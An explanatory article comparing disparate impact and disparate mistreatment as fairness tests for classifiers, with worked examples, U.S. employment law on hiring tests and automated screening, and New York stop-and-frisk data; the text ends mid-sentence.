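# Disparate impact and disparate mistreatment: two fairness tests for classifiers and when to use each

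## What the two tests measure

Disparate impact and disparate mistreatment are two statistical tests of group fairness for classifiers. A classifier is a rule, usually learned from data, that assigns each person to one of two classes, such as "admit" or "reject". The disparate impact test compares how often each group receives a given decision, and the disparate mistreatment test compares how often the classifier is wrong about members of each group.

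The term disparate impact comes from a doctrine in anti-discrimination law about neutral practices with unequal effects. Computer scientists adopted it for the comparison of rates. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) introduced the newer term disparate mistreatment for settings where one can check whether past decisions were correct. At about the same time, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) developed an equivalent test in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and called it equalized odds.

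The two tests often give different results. When the outcome is more common in one group than in the other, a classifier that makes no mistakes passes the mistreatment test but fails the impact test.

### A small example

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for an engineering course at a college. An applicant is qualified if they can do the work. In group A, 60 applicants are qualified, and in group B, 30 are. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the outcome is true. Here the outcome is being qualified, so the base rate is 60% for group A and 30% for group B.

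The college cannot see who is qualified. It has application forms and records of whether earlier students completed the course. That recorded outcome is the label. A learning program searches the old records for patterns that connect the forms to the labels, and produces a classifier that the college can run on new applicants. The ground truth is the fact that the label should record, in this case ability. The label can differ from the ground truth. For example, a capable student may leave because the money ran out and be recorded as a failure. We assume for now that the labels are right.

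The simplest score for a classifier is its accuracy, the share of people it classifies correctly. But a classifier that predicts "no fatal traffic accident" for everyone is almost always right and still useless for assessing risk, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in the *Classification* chapter of their textbook on fairness. It also matters which mistakes a classifier makes, and each decision has four possible outcomes. Suppose the college's classifier admits 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, in both groups.

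| | Admitted | Turned down |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | True positives: 48 in A, 24 in B | False negatives: 12 in A, 6 in B |
| Not qualified | False positives: 8 in A, 14 in B | True negatives: 32 in A, 56 in B |

Zafar and colleagues derive five error measures from a table like this. Each measure is the rate of mistakes among a different set of people, who form its denominator.

| Measure | What it counts | Group A | Group B |
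|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misclassification rate | Mistakes among all applicants | 20 of 100 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| False positive rate | Admissions among the unqualified | 8 of 40 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
| False negative rate | Rejections among the qualified | 12 of 60 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| False discovery rate | Unqualified people among the admitted | 8 of 56 (14%) | 14 of 38 (37%) |
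| False omission rate | Qualified people among the rejected | 12 of 44 (27%) | 6 of 62 (10%) |

So the same classifier treats the groups of applicants equally by three of the measures and unequally by the other two. When base rates differ between groups, no classifier can equalize all five measures unless it is perfect or trivial. This conflict became famous through the COMPAS risk scores used in American courts.

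Which measure matters depends on who is harmed by a mistake. Zafar and colleagues suggest equal false positive rates for pretrial risk assessment, because jailing an innocent person is worse than releasing a guilty one. For loans, they suggest equal false negative rates, so that people who deserve credit are not refused more often in one group than in another. Where a positive prediction leads to something expensive, such as a course of treatment, they suggest equal false discovery rates.

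In this literature, "positive" means only the class that the analyst has numbered 1, which can be a benefit (a loan, a place on a course) or a burden (a police stop, a high-risk flag). A false positive therefore helps an unqualified applicant who is admitted to a course but harms an innocent pedestrian whom the police search. Authors do not agree on a convention. In the stop example of Zafar and colleagues, the positive class is the burden. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) defines positive as the desired outcome, even though one of its examples is the diagnosis of a disease. A claim about false positive rates is therefore easy to misread without knowing which class is positive.

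### The definitions as formulas

In the notation used here, Y is the label (1 or 0), Ŷ is the classifier's decision, G is a person's group and X is everything else on the form. Group A's selection rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A), is the share of the group that the classifier places in class 1.

Zafar and colleagues set three notions side by side. A classifier is free of disparate treatment if knowing the group adds nothing once the other features are known:

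P(Ŷ | X, G) = P(Ŷ | X)

It is free of disparate impact if the selection rates are equal:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

It is free of disparate mistreatment if the error rates are equal. With false positive and false negative rates as the chosen measures, that means both of these:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = B)

Only the mistreatment formulas include the label Y. Checking a classifier for disparate impact therefore requires only a list of decisions and groups, while checking for disparate mistreatment also requires the true outcomes.

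The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) lists six names for the absence of disparate impact: statistical parity, demographic parity, independence, equal acceptance rate, benchmarking and group fairness. Dutch auditors sometimes compare a group's share of the selected people with its share of the population, and Bargh and colleagues prove that this comparison is another form of statistical parity. For disparate mistreatment, equalized odds means that groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. Equal false positive rates alone are called predictive equality, and equal true positive rates alone (the true positive rate is 1 minus the false negative rate) are called equal opportunity. Accuracy parity means equal overall misclassification rates, and it is much weaker than equalized odds, as a later calculation will show.

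Zafar and colleagues use a toy example to distinguish the three notions. Three imaginary classifiers decide which of six pedestrians, three men and three women, to stop because they may be carrying an illegal weapon. The classifiers use two signs: a bulge in the pedestrian's clothing and closeness to a crime scene.

- Classifier 1 treats men and women with the same features alike, so there is no disparate treatment. But it stops all three men and only two of the women (disparate impact), and it misses one of the two armed women and neither of the armed men (disparate mistreatment).
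- Classifier 2 stops two people of each sex, so there is no disparate impact. Its mistakes all fall on the women: it stops the one who is unarmed and lets an armed one pass.
- Classifier 3 has equal stop rates and equal error rates. It still stops a woman and lets a man pass when both have a bulge and neither is near a crime scene, which is disparate treatment.

Classifier 3 passes both the impact test and the mistreatment test. It can pass both because two of the three men and two of the three women are armed, so the base rates are equal.

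### Why unequal base rates set the tests against each other

Everyone whom the college admits is either qualified and rightly admitted or unqualified and wrongly admitted. Let p be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. Then

selection rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Now suppose that the classifier satisfies equalized odds, so that TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. Subtract one group's selection rate from the other's, and most of the terms cancel:

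difference in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × (difference in base rates)

For the college this gives (0.8 − 0.2) × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.18, and the classifier admits 56 people from group A and 38 from group B. The difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. When TPR equals FPR, a qualified applicant has the same chance of admission as an unqualified one, as in a lottery or a policy of admitting everyone.

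Bargh and colleagues state this as a theorem and illustrate it with a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applications. Of 6,000 older applicants with long work histories, 2,000 repay on time (33%); of 2,000 young applicants, 200 do (10%). If the bank picks 30% of each group at random, the selection, true positive and false positive rates are all equal across the groups, but the selection is useless for predicting repayment. If it uses a classifier with a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups, it selects 43% of the older applicants and 34% of the young. If it instead selects 30% of each group and keeps the true positive rate at 70%, the false positive rate must be 10% among the older applicants and about 26% among the young.

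Their paper also shows the conflict geometrically. On a plot with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, all the pairs of rates that give a group with base rate p a selection rate of q lie on a straight line with slope 1 − 1/p. For two groups with different base rates, the lines have different slopes and cross only where the true and false positive rates both equal q, which is on the diagonal of pure chance. A classifier with any skill operates above the diagonal, where the lines do not meet, so the two groups cannot have both the same selection rate and the same error rates.

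Auditors who lack the true outcomes cannot tell from selection rates alone whether error rates are equal across groups. Bargh and colleagues recommend that auditors look for a gap in base rates before they rely on statistical parity. The advice is sound but hard to follow, because an organization that lacks the true outcomes usually cannot measure its base rates either and has to estimate them from another source.

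### The perfect predictor

If the college used a classifier whose every decision matched the label, it would admit 60 people from group A and 30 from group B. The classifier would make no mistakes, so all five error measures would be zero in both groups and it would pass every version of the mistreatment test. But it would fail the impact test badly, because its selection rate in group B would be half that in group A.

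Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that when a classifier selects from two groups at equal rates (demographic parity), the groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. This is because a group's error rate is never smaller than the distance between its selection rate and its base rate. If 60 people in a group are qualified and the college admits 45, at least 15 of its decisions are wrong, whichever 45 it admits. If the two base rates are 60% and 30%, their distances from any common selection rate add up to at least 30 percentage points. With 100 people in each group, that is at least 30 mistakes among the 200.

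The college can choose which mistakes to make. If it admits 60 people from each group, it takes in 30 unqualified people from group B. If it admits 30 from each, it turns away 30 qualified people from group A. If it admits 45 from each, it turns away 15 qualified people from group A and takes in 15 unqualified people from group B.

The last policy selects 45% of each group and misclassifies 15% of each group, so it passes the impact test and also accuracy parity, the weakest version of the mistreatment test. But the mistakes in group A are all wrongful rejections, while those in group B are all wrongful admissions. The false negative rate is 25% in group A and zero in group B, and the false positive rate is zero in group A and 21% in group B. The theorem about incompatible tests concerns equalized odds. It does not rule out accuracy parity, which adds together mistakes that have opposite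 effects on the people concerned. The policy meets both tests by splitting the errors as evenly as possible between the groups. Zhao and Gordon note that when selection rates are equal, at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the gap in base rates, which is 15% here. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) gives the same bound and offers accuracy parity as an alternative because a perfect predictor always satisfies it.

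A weaker requirement forces fewer mistakes. Suppose group B's selection rate only has to reach 80% of group A's, a threshold familiar from American employment law. The fewest mistakes possible is then 18, which comes from admitting all 60 qualified applicants from group A and 48 applicants from group B, 18 of them unqualified. Keeping group B at 30 admissions and admitting fewer qualified applicants from group A would result in 23 mistakes.

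The bound adds the groups' error rates, so it gives a small group the same weight as a large one. A classifier can therefore make few mistakes overall and still decide poorly for a minority. If group A had 1,000 applicants and group B only 10, and the base rates were unchanged, the college could admit 60% of each group with only three mistakes in 1,010 decisions. All three would be in group B, an error rate of 30%.

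### Two objections to demographic parity

Hardt and colleagues argued for equalized odds by making two criticisms of demographic parity. One is that parity does not ensure fairness. The college could admit 30 qualified applicants from group A and 30 unqualified ones from group B and still have equal selection rates. This could happen unintentionally. If the college has few past students from group B, its classifier may have learned almost nothing about who in that group does well, and its choices there will be close to random. The admissions in this example would fail equalized odds, because half of the qualified applicants in group A get in and none of those in group B do.

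Cynthia Dwork and colleagues made the same complaint earlier in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), which described ways a decision maker could satisfy statistical parity and still treat people unfairly. A hostile employer could deliberately choose weak candidates from a group to build up a bad record and justify turning the group away later. Something milder apparently happens in hiring, where auditors check that a firm interviews enough minority candidates but nobody checks that it invites the best ones. An advertiser could show a product to members of a group who are likely to want it and to people outside the group who are not, with equal exposure but very unequal effect. This last example is also a problem for equalized odds, because any comparison of group averages leaves the decision maker some freedom over whom to choose within each group.

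The other complaint about demographic parity is that it rules out the perfect predictor, Ŷ = Y, which, Hardt and colleagues write, "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome". Equalized odds always allows the perfect predictor. It also becomes easier to satisfy as the classifier gets more accurate, so the decision maker has a reason to collect better data on the groups that the classifier handles worst. Greater accuracy would move the college further from demographic parity, because its 80% classifier admits applicants in the proportion 56 to 38 and a perfect one would widen the gap to 60 to 30.

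Equalized odds, like demographic parity, tests only the joint statistics of decision, label and group. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations that no such test can distinguish. In one, a lender adds a borrower's group, or a stand-in for it such as the language spoken at home, to an otherwise neutral score because doing so improves the predictions. In the other, the lender uses only the borrower's wealth, which directly determines repayment and happens to differ between groups. Most people would object to the group-based score and be less troubled by the one based on wealth, yet the joint statistics can be identical. They conclude that their measure can point to possible unfairness but cannot certify that a classifier is fair.

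### What the argument takes for granted

The perfect predictor is perfect only at predicting its label. Calling it beyond criticism assumes that the label is true and is the right thing to predict.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, call a fairness metric "bias preserving" if a classifier that reproduces its labels without error always satisfies it. They see this property as a reason for suspicion, because such a metric takes any inequality in the labels as given. Equalized odds is the clearest case, since it requires equal decision rates across groups among people with the same label but does not test whether the labels are fair. The paper counts 13 of the 20 metrics in a 2018 review as bias preserving. If the labels are past hiring decisions, a classifier that matches them perfectly copies the prejudices of past managers and passes all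 13. Wachter and colleagues do not conclude that demographic parity is always better, because approving loans at equal rates across groups could bankrupt borrowers who cannot repay. They want someone to decide whether the inequality in the labels is acceptable before using a bias-preserving metric.

Both papers accept much of this. Hardt and colleagues advise users to choose reliable target variables and warn that the measurement of the target may be biased. Zafar and colleagues recommend the impact test when historical decisions are untrustworthy and there is no ground truth, and the mistreatment test when the truth can be established. Their treatment of loans shows that the choice of test depends on the label. They list loan approval as a case for the impact test, since biased officers may have made the old decisions, but elsewhere in the paper they use it to illustrate equal false negative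 rates. Both uses can be right because the label can differ. A record of whether the borrower repaid is a better label than a record of what a loan officer decided, though it exists only for people who got a loan.

Suppose that the college's 30 qualified applicants in group B are only those whom the records would show as completing the course, and that another 30 have the ability but would drop out for lack of money. The perfect predictor of the label rejects those 30. Its false negative rate in group B is zero measured against the label, but 50% measured against ability. A classifier that admitted all 60 able applicants from each group would make no mistakes about ability, but measured against the label it would have a false positive rate of 43% in group B and would fail the mistreatment test.

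An accurate label may still be the wrong basis for a decision. Even if those 30 applicants would drop out, the college can ask whether poverty should count against them. Ramnarayan (2018), in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, argues that when past mistreatment explains the difference in base rates, the current rates may be a poor guide and statistical parity may come closer to fairness. He would rather build the reasons for the gap into the fairness criterion than impose parity without knowing them.

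The college can also influence the outcome it is trying to predict. The standard mathematics of classification assumes that a prediction does not affect the outcome. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give student dropout as a case where this assumption fails, because a college that expects a student to leave can step in to prevent it. With a bursary, the 30 applicants whom the perfect predictor rejects might complete the course, and the base rate in group B would then be 60%.

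## Hiring tests and the four-fifths rule

American courts and agencies compared selection rates for decades before computer scientists applied the comparison to classifiers. The courts and agencies developed it for hiring, where an employer may use a test or a diploma requirement to reject people without knowing whether it predicts who can do the job.

### Griggs v. Duke Power

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Before it took effect in July 1965, Duke Power's plant in Draper, North Carolina, hired Black workers only into its labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any other department. On the day the law took effect, the company began to require new hires outside the labor department to have a high school diploma and pass two general aptitude tests.

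The requirements applied to everyone but affected white and Black candidates differently. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. In another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used.

Black employees sued, and in 1971 the Supreme Court ruled for them unanimously in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that a requirement is unlawful despite good intentions if it works as a "built-in headwind" against a group and is unrelated to the ability to do the job. Duke Power had never studied whether its requirements predicted performance, and white workers who had joined the better departments under the old rules, without a diploma or a test, were still doing well there.

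Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A case of disparate-impact liability now has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice has an unequal effect on a protected group.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer proves this, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer as well with a less unequal effect, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

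The statistical test for disparate impact measures only unequal effects. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call what it measures "impact disparity", because a classifier can satisfy the technical criterion and still fall short of the legal and ethical aims behind it. A practice with very unequal effects is also lawful if the employer can justify it and there is no better alternative. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, stresses that the law forbids only unjustified impact. Charlotte Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, from 2021 to 2025.

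The employer's proof relies on ground truth, which here means how well people do the job. In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which describe how to validate a test. One method is to compare people's test scores with a measure of their later work, such as output or supervisors' ratings. Another is to show that the test is a sample of the job, like a typing test for a typist. The guidelines also describe a form of unfairness in which a group scores lower on the test but performs no worse at work. This is close to disparate mistreatment because it compares predictions with outcomes for each group. Employment law therefore uses selection rates to identify practices that employers must defend, and evidence about job performance to judge the defense.

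### The four-fifths rule

The guidelines contain a rule of thumb for spotting an unequal effect. An employer divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. If the result, known as the impact ratio, is below four-fifths (0.8), the agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose that 250 people from three groups apply to a warehouse company:

| Group | Applicants | Hired | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
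|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 60 | 50% | 1.00 |
| B | 80 | 36 | 45% | 0.90 |
| C | 50 | 18 | 36% | 0.72 |

Group B passes and group C fails. Two more hires from group C would raise its selection rate to 40% and its ratio to exactly 0.8.

The impact ratio is unreliable in small samples. Suppose a shop hires five of ten applicants from one group and one of five from another. The ratio is 0.4, well below the four-fifths threshold, but one more hire from the second group would raise it to 0.8, which just meets it. If the shop had chosen its six hires at random from the 15 applicants, the second group would have received at most one job 29% of the time.

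With large samples, the four-fifths rule can instead pass a gap that is too big to attribute to chance. A company that hires 50% of 10,000 applicants from one group and 42% of 10,000 from another has an impact ratio of 0.84 and passes. The gap is 800 jobs and more than eleven times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The guidelines let agencies discount a large gap that rests on small numbers and treat a smaller gap as adverse if it is both statistically and practically significant.

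The ratio also depends on whether one counts passes or failures. If 99% of one group and 96% of another pass a background check, the ratio of pass rates is 0.97, but the second group fails four times as often.

In *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2015) turned the rule into a condition on classifiers. For groups A and C in the table, a classifier has disparate impact if

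P(Ŷ = 1 | G = C) / P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) ≤ 0.8

Lipton and colleagues call the general version, with any percentage in place of 80, the p-% rule.

Feldman and colleagues showed that breaking the rule is connected to how easily someone could guess a person's group. Suppose an observer sees only the warehouse company's decisions about groups A and C, and guesses that everyone it hired is from A and everyone it rejected is from C. The guess is wrong for 50% of group A and 36% of group C, an average of 43%, which is better than the 50% of a coin toss. In general, if a classifier selects a share β of the disadvantaged group and breaks the four-fifths rule, this way of guessing has an average error of at most

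1/2 − β/8

For group C, β is 0.36 and the limit is 45.5%. If nobody can guess the group from the application forms with an error that low, then no classifier that uses those forms and hires 36% of group C can break the four-fifths rule. An auditor can therefore check the data before anyone trains a classifier on it. For data that fail the check, Feldman and colleagues proposed a repair that shifts the scores so that every group has the same distribution but keeps the order of people within each group.

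### Why an employer cannot count its errors

The mistreatment test requires data on who was qualified, including among the applicants the employer rejected. Suppose the warehouse company reviews its 18 hires from group C after a year and finds that 16 are good workers and two are not. It can calculate a false discovery rate of 11%, but not a false negative rate, because it never saw the 32 rejected applicants at work. The false negative rate could be anything from zero, if none of them would have done well, to 67%, if all of them would have. The false positive rate could be anything from 6% to 100%. The company therefore cannot check equalized odds without further evidence or strong assumptions. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that are known only for people who received a particular decision, and police stops raise the same problem.

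An employer has a record of its hiring decision on every applicant, but those decisions are not ground truth about who would do the job well. A classifier trained on Duke Power's decisions from before 1965 would have learned to send every Black applicant to the labor department. Supervisors' ratings are closer to a measure of job performance, though a biased supervisor can distort them too.

Occasionally there is evidence about the people a test rejects, as there was for Duke Power's white employees without diplomas. Burrows describes a trucking company that refused to hire women as drivers because of a test it could not show was related to the job, although many of them had already done the work successfully. The EEOC obtained a settlement for the women in 2021. Such evidence can discredit a test, but it covers only people who happened to get the job another way, so it is a poor basis for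 estimating error rates across all applicants.

An employer could get better evidence by hiring some applicants regardless of their scores and following their progress. This is expensive when a bad hire can do damage, and few employers would volunteer to do it.

### Ricci v. DeStefano and the cost of equal outcomes

When base rates differ between groups, an employer that equalizes its selection rates may pass over qualified candidates for unqualified ones. Zafar and colleagues call this reverse discrimination and cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case.

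In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), as did 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). The impact ratios were 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates, both far below four-fifths. Only the ten highest scorers were eligible for the eight vacant posts, and all ten were white. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit and threw out the results. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued.

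The Court ruled for them five to four. It held that discarding the results because of the successful candidates' race was disparate treatment, unless the city had a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would lose a disparate-impact case. The low ratios alone did not provide that basis, because the city would have lost only if the examinations were not job-related or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with a less unequal effect. The majority found no strong evidence of either.

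*Ricci* shows that an attempt to avoid unequal outcomes can harm real people. It gives weaker evidence that those people were the best qualified, because nobody had observed the candidates as lieutenants. A passing score is a prediction of performance, not the ground truth. In her dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg pointed out that the 60% weight on the written part came from a union contract, and that other cities tested command skills with simulated emergencies. If the examination was a poor measure of leadership, the city might have wronged qualified people whether or not it used the results.

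The other reply is that the doctrine does not require equal selection rates. An employer with a low impact ratio can justify its test or find a better one. Since 1991 Title VII has also barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex. That prohibition would probably rule out the repair Feldman and colleagues proposed, at least for an employment test.

It also rules out the most accurate way of equalizing the rates. Lipton and colleagues prove that a decision maker who must reach a given impact ratio loses the least accuracy by setting a separate threshold for each group. Doing so adds the most promising rejected applicants from the disadvantaged group and drops the least promising selected applicants from the other. Many developers instead use group membership during training to equalize the rates, then withhold it from the finished classifier. This approach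 seems easier to defend under *Ricci*, because the Court left employers free to consider fairness while they design a test.

Lipton and colleagues use 2,000 imaginary job applicants to show how bringing men's and women's hiring rates together can go wrong. The men average 11 years of experience and the women five. The employer used to hire on experience alone, so it hired far more men. The data also include hair length, which is irrelevant to the job, but the women tend to have longer hair. A program that must bring the hiring rates together without using an applicant's sex in its decisions learns to favor long hair. It hires some long-haired men and rejects some short-haired women whom a rule based only on experience would have hired.

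That is a good argument against trying to improve the ratio with whatever data are available. It does not show that the original rule was right, because the label in the example is the old employer's decision and nobody checks whether 11 years of experience makes a better worker than five. Such an employer would do better to validate the experience requirement first.

### Testing automated screening

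New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies the impact test to hiring software. An employer that relies on an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year, and must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

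The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a plaintiff's lawyer might use the figure in a lawsuit. The law also doesn't require the auditor to check whether the scores predict job performance. A published audit therefore covers only the tool's unequal effect on different groups, and a tool that ranked applicants at random would do well on it.

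For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Some employers that published neither may have been within the law, because it leaves them to judge whether their software counts as a covered tool. Employers with poor ratios also have a reason to decide that their software does not count, so the published audits are probably not a representative sample.

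In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that software has screened them. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

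The largest court case on automated screening is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organizations. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, which falls under a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. More than 15,000 joined. In June 2026 the court also allowed claims under California law to proceed, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

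On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age group and to refuse nationwide classes for the claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday says it makes no hiring decisions, each customer switches on and configures the disputed features, and there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The court has made no finding on these arguments. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

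The case shows that even the simpler test can be hard to apply. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. Without ages, nobody can calculate a selection rate for applicants over 40. The plaintiffs also have to connect any gap to a particular feature, even though hundreds of employers used different settings and recruiters made the final choices.

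### The federal retreat

Applicants still bring such cases, but the federal government has largely stopped. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies in Executive Order 14281 to "deprioritize enforcement" of laws to the extent that they include disparate-impact liability. According to the order, the doctrine creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory.

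On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. Under the opinion, an employer only has to show that a practice is reasonable, is useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. A plaintiff has to show that the practice directly caused the unequal outcomes and identify an equally effective alternative that would reduce them. The opinion also rejects the EEOC's requirements for validation studies, according to The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC’s Disparate-Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026).

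This would change the employer's defense more than the impact ratio calculation. Validation requires an employer to compare its test with people's actual work. If a test only had to seem useful, an employer could defend a low impact ratio without that comparison. Burrows disputes the opinion's premise, arguing that the doctrine does not force employers to favor anyone because it protects people of every race and sex equally and lets employers use job-related requirements. Both sides have some merit. The law does not demand equal selection rates, but *Ricci* shows that an employer who fears a lawsuit may act as if it did.

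The opinion binds only the EEOC (Epstein Becker Green, *The Death of Disparate Impact*). It is not a court ruling and does not change the statute, but other agencies have followed it. The federal government's personnel office removed the guidelines from its hiring rules, effective July 31, and the Labor Department rescinded its regulations containing them, effective October 26.

The EEOC has not yet completed its own withdrawal. Its published timetable called for a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. The proposal went to the White House for review in October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but no final rule appears to have followed by early December. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records of selection by race, sex and ethnicity. That could matter more than the loss of the four-fifths rule to anyone who wants to measure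 selection rates, because the rule is easy to apply without official guidance if the data exist.

On August 7, 2026, the FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, announced that it lacks the authority to bring disparate-impact claims and will no longer pursue them, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement*. It will still pursue disparate treatment in lending, and it agreed to loosen some obligations from earlier settlements with car dealers. The FTC's change affects consumers more than job applicants, as does a 2026 rule that removed disparate impact from federal credit regulations.

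Title VII itself still contains all three steps, and private plaintiffs can sue under it. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) warns employers that states are also enforcing their own standards. In Connecticut, a law in force since October 2026 prevents employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims. An employer whose software produces a low impact ratio still has to prove in court that the software is job-related. If the EEOC withdraws its guidelines, employers will no longer have an officially approved way to prove this, and judges will have to decide how much weight to give the old validation standards.

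## Police stops in New York

Weapon stops, the example Zafar and colleagues chose, are a natural place to try the mistreatment test. An officer who searches a pedestrian for a weapon learns within minutes whether the suspicion was right, whereas an employer never sees how the applicants it rejected would have done the job.

American police may briefly stop a person on reasonable suspicion of a crime, which requires more than a hunch but less than probable cause. The Supreme Court set this standard in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). An officer who reasonably suspects that the person is armed and dangerous may also frisk them, which means patting down their outer clothing. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) recorded 685,724 stops in 2011, the peak year, according to the New York Civil Liberties Union's *Stop-and-Frisk Data*, which compiles police figures. In 2013 a federal court ruled in *Floyd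 et al v. The City of New York et al* that the city had violated the constitutional bans on unreasonable searches and unequal treatment. The court also appointed a monitor, who still audits the department.

### Six pedestrians and three classifiers

In the toy example of Zafar and colleagues, the three classifiers make these decisions about the six pedestrians:

| Pedestrian | Bulge in clothing | Near a crime scene | Armed | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
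|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Man 2 | Yes | No | Yes | Stop | Stop | Let pass |
| Man 3 | No | Yes | No | Stop | Let pass | Stop |
| Woman 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stop | Let pass | Stop |
| Woman 2 | Yes | No | No | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Woman 3 | No | No | Yes | Let pass | Stop | Let pass |

A false positive here is an unarmed person whom the police stop, and a false negative is an armed person who walks on.

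| | Selection rate (men, women) | False positive rate (men, women) | False negative rate (men, women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 100%, 67% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 50% |
| Classifier 2 | 67%, 67% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 50% |
| Classifier 3 | 67%, 67% | 100%, 100% | 50%, 50% |

Only Classifier 3 passes both tests, but it is wrong about four of the six people, more than either of the others. Classifier 2 is wrong about only two. A classifier can have equal error rates across groups and still make many mistakes.

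The two tests do not conflict in this example because the base rates are equal. A perfect classifier would stop the four armed people and pass both tests. If Woman 3 were unarmed, a perfect classifier would stop two men and one woman and fail the impact test.

Zafar and colleagues recommend comparing error rates where the truth can be established and selection rates where past decisions cannot be trusted. This rule seems to favor the disparate mistreatment test for weapon stops, since a search shows whether the person had a weapon. They reason that an auditor who knows which stops were right can distinguish a gap that reflects who is armed from one that reflects bias.

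### What officers found

In *Precinct or Prejudice?*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) studied 760,502 stops from 2008 to 2012 in which the officer suspected criminal possession of a weapon. They counted a stop as successful if the officer found a weapon. An arrest would have been a less reliable label, because officers have more discretion over arrests and may make one for an unrelated reason, such as drugs.

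Researchers trained a statistical model on 301,513 stops from 2009 and 2010, using only information available before each stop, such as the place, the time, the person's appearance and the officer's stated reasons. They then used the model to estimate the chance of finding a weapon in each of 288,158 stops from 2011 and 2012. In pairs of stops where only one produced a weapon, the model gave that stop the higher estimate 83% of the time.

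Officers found a weapon in about 3% of the later stops. It was usually a knife, and only about a tenth of the weapons were guns. In 43% of the stops, the estimated chance of finding anything was below 1%. The results differed greatly by race:

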